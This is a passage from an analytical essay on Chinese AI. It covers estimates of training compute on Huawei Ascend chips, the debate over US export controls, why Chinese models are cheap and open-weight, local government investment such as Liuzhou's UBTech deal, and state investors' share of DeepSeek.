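| Active parameters | About 48 billion | Disclosed by Meituan |
| Training text | Over 35 trillion tokens | Disclosed by Meituan |
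| Number of chips | 50,000 | Widely reported, but not in the model card |
| Type of chip | Similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B | Inferred from Meituan's remarks on memory |
| Share of each chip's peak speed achieved | 30% | Assumed, from a Huawei run on about 6,000 chips |
| Share of time spent making progress | 40% to 75% | Assumed |

The result is about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, mentions "millions of accelerator-days", which literally means at least two million, or 40 days, also on 50,000 chips. The estimate is therefore about the right size but may be a little low. The number of chips is less certain than the headlines suggest. According to xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, the company's official material gives neither the number of chips nor their type.

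Meituan says it finished the run without having to return to an earlier saved version. Outsiders can't check this, but the account is consistent with the arithmetic. A Chinese company can therefore probably complete a very large training run on domestic chips. How efficiently it can do so is unclear, because Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. Outside tests put LongCat below the frontier, level with smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

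Kimi K3, which came much closer to the frontier, is a harder test. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training it took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, though their formula, with K3's 104 billion active parameters, gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Moonshot hasn't said how many tokens it used, so they assumed the same number as LongCat, 35 trillion. If Moonshot used twice as many, the compute estimate would double.

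On those assumptions, 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could repeat the run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. The final run may account for only a fifth of the computation used to develop a model, because developers first test designs on smaller versions. The analysis therefore concludes that a K3-scale project would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips for much of a year. No Chinese lab is known to have tried this. Asia Society's visitors heard in July that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips that Chinese labs access through partners abroad.

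### How many chips China can make

Huawei can't easily spare that many. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. Because each Ascend is weaker, they add up to less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will produce.

Most of the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the stockpile would run out and that Chinese-made memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2026. Without smuggling, it expected Huawei to make fewer chips that year than the 805,000 it forecast for 2025.

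Patel and colleagues were about right on memory but wrong about the number of chips. Epoch AI puts the number of Ascends with Chinese high-bandwidth memory at 240,000. But Huawei also planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR, a version of its new chip that uses slower, more plentiful memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei partly got around this by designing the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, where memory speed matters less. The doubled output is therefore real but overstates how much Chinese capacity has grown. The remaining chips depend on old stock and smuggled parts.

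That leaves about 320,000 of the 950DT, the chip that Cunningham's estimates for K3 assume. A single K3-scale project could occupy between a sixth and a third of them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and plans to use them for inference, not training. Filling the order could take Huawei more than a year, according to Outlook Business. China can probably train a K3-scale model on its own chips, but only by giving up many other uses for them.

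The 4% figure compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's, not China's computing power with America's. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rented abroad. Other Chinese chipmakers add to the supply. Cambricon, for example, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. But these firms compete with Huawei for scarce memory, and their chips are hard to combine with Huawei's in one training run because the software and networking differ.

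### Whether the controls work

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that China's domestic stack is approaching "practical self-sufficiency", though with a substantial loss of efficiency. In their view, the controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them. Their conclusion is more cautious than the title of an earlier Tech Buzz China issue, *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (2026).

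There is good evidence that the shortage has shaped model designs. Meituan moved some of LongCat's work from calculation to memory lookup and developed new methods for spreading the model across weaker chips. DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips (Shan, Quilici and Chen 2026). But American labs also want cheaper models, and DeepSeek's parent company was working on efficiency before the controls existed. The controls are therefore a better explanation for Chinese models' suitability for Huawei's hardware than for their efficiency.

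Ma has not publicly endorsed Cunningham's conclusion, but what she said about the controls' effects in an interview with the podcast The Negotiation is compatible with it. She stressed how resilient and adaptable Chinese AI companies are. She does not appear to have said whether the United States should keep the controls.

Supporters of the controls think a single successful training run is the wrong test. Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the total computing power a country can produce is what matters. He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting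 with Chris McGuire*. He therefore has a stake in a policy the government developed in those years. Still, his forecast for 2026 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate.

His reading of Chinese policy has proved less accurate. In December 2025 he thought the Chinese government was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's H20 to negotiate for better chips. The United States had just agreed to sell the much better H200, but the Chinese government then restricted that too. He also warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, but far fewer arrived.

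DeepSeek's experience supports the case for controls. In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, adds that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 covered only the final run and left out hundreds of experiments. When users rushed to DeepSeek in early 2025, it suffered outages and stopped accepting new sign-ups. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of chips far more likely. DeepSeek was still short of chips in 2026, when it said that the price of its larger V4 model could fall once Huawei delivered enough Ascend 950s, according to index.vn.

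The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to, and their dispute is mainly over what the controls should achieve. CSIS accepts that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. Epoch AI writes that they have not stopped Huawei from competing but have made it harder, slower and more expensive, which is close to what Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say about Chinese developers. The controls have failed, or soon will, if the aim was to prevent China from building a strong model, but they are working if the aim was to limit how many experiments Chinese labs can run and how many users they can serve.

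The right test depends on the policy's purpose. An army that wants AI for cyberattacks or weapons design may need only one good enough model and the chips to run it, so export controls are a weak way to stop China from using AI for military purposes. They are better suited to keeping a general lead in AI. That lead would matter more if AI takes over AI research, because a lab's research effort would then depend on how many copies of its best model it can run, which depends on its supply of inference chips.

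It is also hard to say how much of China's disadvantage the controls caused. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made over five million Ascend chips in 2026, which suggests a very large effect. McGuire goes further, saying a lack of chips is the main reason Chinese cloud companies invest only a seventh as much in data centres as American ones. Ma offers another explanation, which is that Chinese investors are cautious. If she is right, Chinese companies would have spent less than their American rivals even with free access to Nvidia chips, and the controls explain less of the gap.

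The strongest objection to the controls is that they could help China in the long run. Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that the controls often strengthen Chinese self-reliance and research. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial reason to agree, called the move of Chinese AI to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Shortages push Chinese labs onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the labs find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for the next lab to use. But Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Chinese government would also keep supporting domestic chips if the controls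 ended, so lifting them might not bring back Nvidia's Chinese customers.

Graylin concluded, in Asia Society's account, that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly", because Chinese labs have adapted to scarce computing power and further tightening would achieve less. He wrote this four months before the November rule on remote access, which threatens the offshore training he had described. If the rule holds, labs that trained on rented Blackwell chips will have to find other suppliers abroad or compete for the Ascend chips that DeepSeek wants for its users.

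## Why Chinese AI is cheap and open, and what the government wants from it

Chinese AI companies charge little for their models despite a chip shortage that would normally push prices up. Many also let anyone download their models for free. Ma attributes the low prices mainly to conditions inside China, but the free downloads need a separate explanation.

### Low prices

In her October 2026 interview with Leong, Ma said that China is trying to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and that this is partly "market reality". Chinese customers are very sensitive to price. Incomes are much lower than in many developed countries, and manufacturing makes up a far larger share of the economy and the workforce. Leong's introduction, summarizing her view in his own words, attributes cheap AI to "brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan".

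Incomes matter because the value of saved time depends on wages. Software that saves a worker ten hours a month is worth up to $500 to an employer who pays $50 an hour, but only $100 to one who pays $10. A manufacturer with thin margins who wants a model in every machine will also refuse to pay much per model.

This limits what Chinese companies can charge, and competition pushes prices lower still. DeepSeek started a price war in May 2024 by offering its V2 model for about 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon cut their own prices. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that two years later companies were still offering discounts to win market share, and analysts expected further cuts as models became more alike.

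Lower costs also help explain the low prices. Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, estimates that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as foreign ones. Labs would then have less to recover from customers, but the price of a token depends more on the cost of inference. Scarce compute has pushed labs to design models that are cheap to run, but it has also made serving more users expensive.

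Ma's explanation works less well for low prices abroad, where many customers could pay more. Asia Society's visitors to the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 found that text models earn little in China and that the labs' growth now comes mainly from overseas demand. The labs now depend on exports, though exports may not have caused the low prices.

The Guardian columnist Phillip Inman thinks cheap Chinese AI is a greater export threat than cheap electric cars. *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026) summarises his argument that Britain should reject it to protect its industry and data. Such harm could occur without a Chinese plan, because companies used to fierce competition at home may behave the same way abroad. Chinese contacts gave Asia Society's visitors a similar explanation and signalled that the government was willing to make companies show more restraint. They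 had an obvious reason to deny a deliberate export campaign, but their account fits the history of the price war.

American companies have had to respond. Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI planned to cut the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase.

### Open weights

A company can sell AI cheaply without releasing its models' weights. ByteDance, which has always kept its models closed (Thorbecke, 2026), still joined the price war. But open weights help keep prices down, because any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it. The developer then can't charge much more than the cost of running it.

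Ma does not appear to have published a full explanation of why Chinese labs release their weights. Her April remark that large models help with marketing and fundraising was about size, and she didn't say whether the models' weights were open. Open releases could also help with both, since investors and customers can see outsiders test the models. Ma also compared open-source collaboration in China and the United States on the podcast The Negotiation, but the episode summary doesn't include her conclusions.

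In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, says he thinks Chinese companies probably chose openness for commercial reasons, to catch up with American rivals and quickly win as many users as possible. Openness helps an unfamiliar lab gain users because they can try its model without a contract, adapt it to their needs and run it on their own servers. Running it themselves matters to foreigners who don't want their data sent to China, which happens when they use DeepSeek's own chatbot.

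The results are consistent with this. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads and become a common starting point for other developers. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), reports that in September 2025, 63% of new models on Hugging Face that were adapted from existing ones had a Chinese base.

Turning users into revenue is harder than attracting them. Alibaba can sell cloud services to people who adopt its Qwen models, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Alibaba's openness as an infrastructure strategy. DeepSeek has no large cloud business and has instead reportedly installed models on-site for Chinese public bodies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to credit the model, which gives it publicity. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone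 yet knows how profitable these strategies will be.

Scarce compute may be another reason Chinese labs release their models' weights. A lab without enough chips to serve all its users can let other companies run the model on theirs. This could have helped DeepSeek, which ran short of capacity in early 2025, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, also releases weights.

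The government's role is harder to date. Meinhardt and colleagues trace official support for open-source AI to a national plan in 2017, so Lambert's claim that AI was probably a fringe issue for the government before DeepSeek became famous seems too strong. But they found that this support mostly consisted of favourable conditions, with little direct subsidy for open-weight developers. The government is also unlikely to have required openness, because Baidu argued for closed models until June 2025, when it released its Ernie 4.5 weights, apparently under pressure from competitors.

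Official support has since become much more explicit. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of China's international AI strategy. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, argues in Asia Society's account that his speech completed a gradual shift. She also thinks his commitment goes beyond open weights to include sharing know-how and infrastructure. Companies therefore seem to have chosen open weights first, in a setting that already favoured open source, and the government then made their success part of its diplomacy.

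If companies release open models for commercial reasons, they should close them when that becomes more profitable. Alibaba had begun to do so by April 2026, though Thorbecke expected open Chinese models to remain dominant for years. In July, lab leaders told Asia Society's visitors that Alibaba's move was a business decision and that they faced no government pressure to close their own models. DeepSeek intended to keep releasing its weights.

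Yet that same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limits on foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Alvin Wang Graylin suggests that the labs may not have known, that officials may disagree among themselves, or that the limits may be narrower than a general ban on open weights. Xi's speech makes a general ban less likely, but the government could still hold back a few of the strongest models.

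### What the government wants

Ma told Leong that the Chinese government wants the best AI technology to survive, without its developers going bankrupt too early. She said officials also want it deployed at scale on a domestic stack, free from foreign interference and at a falling price. In her account, they are not trying to build a "multi-trillion dollar AI behemoth".

This is her paraphrase, but official plans support much of it. Kong and Li (2026) explain in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* that the recommendations for China's next five-year plan include an "AI+" initiative to put AI into every sector of the economy. Lambert quotes a Beijing city plan that aimed for three to five general models, 100 industry-specific models and 1,000 successful applications by the end of 2025.

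The central government also tracks AI use. Its National Data Administration said in March 2026 that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to Fortune (2026). This 1,400-fold rise in volume doesn't show how much the work was worth.

Officials may still care about frontier AI. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. The state's national AI fund has also invested in DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI. Ma's remark is more convincing about how large and powerful officials want any one company to become than about how capable they want its models to be.

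The aims she lists also conflict. Officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 even though Chinese chips are less efficient, so they accept higher costs in exchange for independence. Price wars make AI cheaper but can bankrupt companies the government wants to survive. Graylin noted that the Shanghai conference had more than 100 models on display in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

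### Liuzhou and public capital

Local governments do much of the work of spreading AI. Liuzhou, for example, has a deal with the robot maker UBTech. The city is a major car-making base, and humanoid robots use many of the same parts as electric cars. Funds linked to the city government own shares in UBTech, and the government pays for the centre where workers demonstrate tasks to the company's robots. UBTech also trains its humanoids in a local car factory.

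The city plans to sell the resulting data to other robot companies and use it to persuade them to move there. Ma says the government regards data from the factories as a local asset because it paid to build up local manufacturing. If more robot makers come, the city gains suppliers and jobs, and its factories may buy the robots. Asia Society's visitors heard that superiors judge local leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and a project like this could help with nearly all of them.

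Ma acknowledges that the arrangement is partly circular. UBTech sold over 1,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and its revenue from them rose about 23-fold. But if a government owns part of a company and also pays for its projects, the company's rising sales may partly reflect public spending.

Cities once competed for companies mainly with tax rebates, subsidies and cheap land. The central government has made these harder to offer under its campaign against "involution", competition so intense that nobody gains from it. Cities now rely more on buying shares, whose value officials must later account for, unlike a subsidy that is gone once spent. Ma says fund managers try hard to avoid losses, so companies with state investors face pressure to become profitable early. Large companies can face even more pressure, because state-linked funds often own their shares and want steadily improving cash flow.

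The pressure forces companies to find customers and learn from them. Ma thinks it also pushes some products onto the market too soon, such as humanoid robots. Graylin reports that start-ups planning to expand overseas often resist state investment because it may make foreign customers distrust them.

Ma describes financial discipline but also saw "waste and hype," and the two can coexist because each city decides separately what to fund. Officials fear missing the next industry on the scale of electric cars, so many back similar companies. Investments that look careful individually can add up to far too many robot makers. More than 200 exhibited in Shanghai, where participants expected the field to shrink within one to two years. Public funds will probably lose money on many of those that fail.

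Liuzhou's centre could be among the losses. Ma agrees with Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, that simulation and video will probably replace the slow human demonstrations the centre depends on. She expects local governments to move their money to whatever works better. That is plausible, but moving the money wouldn't make the old data easier to sell. Hao Chen, whose research covers UBTech, told Harvard Kennedy School that the company's robots had made some progress but needed much more improvement.

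Officials also have to consider jobs. Ma found anxiety about AI in China but little anger. Many young people don't want repetitive factory work, so automating it causes less resentment. Service and gig work, such as driving, is more sensitive because it supports people who can't find other jobs. By some estimates it employs 240 million people. Ma therefore expects the government to encourage AI in general but move carefully with robotaxis and similar services. She cites a court ruling that companies can't dismiss workers just because AI would cut costs. One ruling is limited evidence of national policy, but caution would make sense for local leaders, whose superiors judge them on employment and stability.

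### DeepSeek and state control

Liuzhou's example explains the robot industry much better than it explains frontier models. A city can offer a robot maker factories, suppliers and a place to test its machines. Frontier labs mainly need chips and researchers, and the central government has more influence than any city over which chips labs can get. DeepSeek succeeded without a deal like UBTech's.

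American critics have nevertheless described DeepSeek as an arm of the state. In March 2025 OpenAI, a competitor, told the US government that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". There was little evidence at the time that it was subsidized. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund that paid for its work, and Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that it succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support". It did benefit indirectly from public spending on universities and research. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level meeting only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

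Control differs from ownership, because a government can restrict a company it doesn't own. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions, as well as the government's crackdown on technology companies from late 2020. If the reports are right, the travel restrictions show that officials consider DeepSeek's staff important and can limit what they do, but not that officials choose its research or run the company. The government has similar power over Alibaba and other private companies, so calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" in this sense does little to distinguish it from them.

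DeepSeek has since taken state money. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round. Liang supplied about 20 billion himself, which helped him keep control, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). A second round in October raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions took part. They provided 27% of the money, up from 2% in June, according to a summary of the report by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that registration records list the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

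The state's share of the company is much smaller than its share of the money. Zheng (郑, 2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* ("DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Closes: Who Are the 31 Investors?"), reports that the second-round investors hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through a partnership. If their shares are in proportion to what they paid, state investors own:

0.27 × 17.265% ≈ 4.7%

The national AI fund's investment in June adds only about 0.2 percentage points, bringing the total to roughly 5%. The fund is the only outside investor from the first round with votes, and the second-round investors have none. Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State* presents that small voting stake as a way to align DeepSeek with the domestic stack and steer it towards Chinese chips. The fund can't outvote Liang, so any such influence must come from its connection to the government. DeepSeek also hasn't given up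 on Nvidia. Zhidongxi relays that it doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's best chips had become more expensive.

The second round also tests Ma's April comments about cautious public capital. State-owned telecom, finance and insurance companies each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek, which Graylin says has no conventional business model. Liang had told investors in May that he was interested only in making models more intelligent. State investors will evidently wait for profits when a company is already famous. But they didn't fund DeepSeek's early research, which supports Ma's narrower claim that Chinese investors avoid open-ended projects before anyone knows whether they will work. Zheng reports that DeepSeek is also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, which accepts companies that don't yet make a profit. State investors could then recover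 their money by selling shares, even if DeepSeek earned little from its models.
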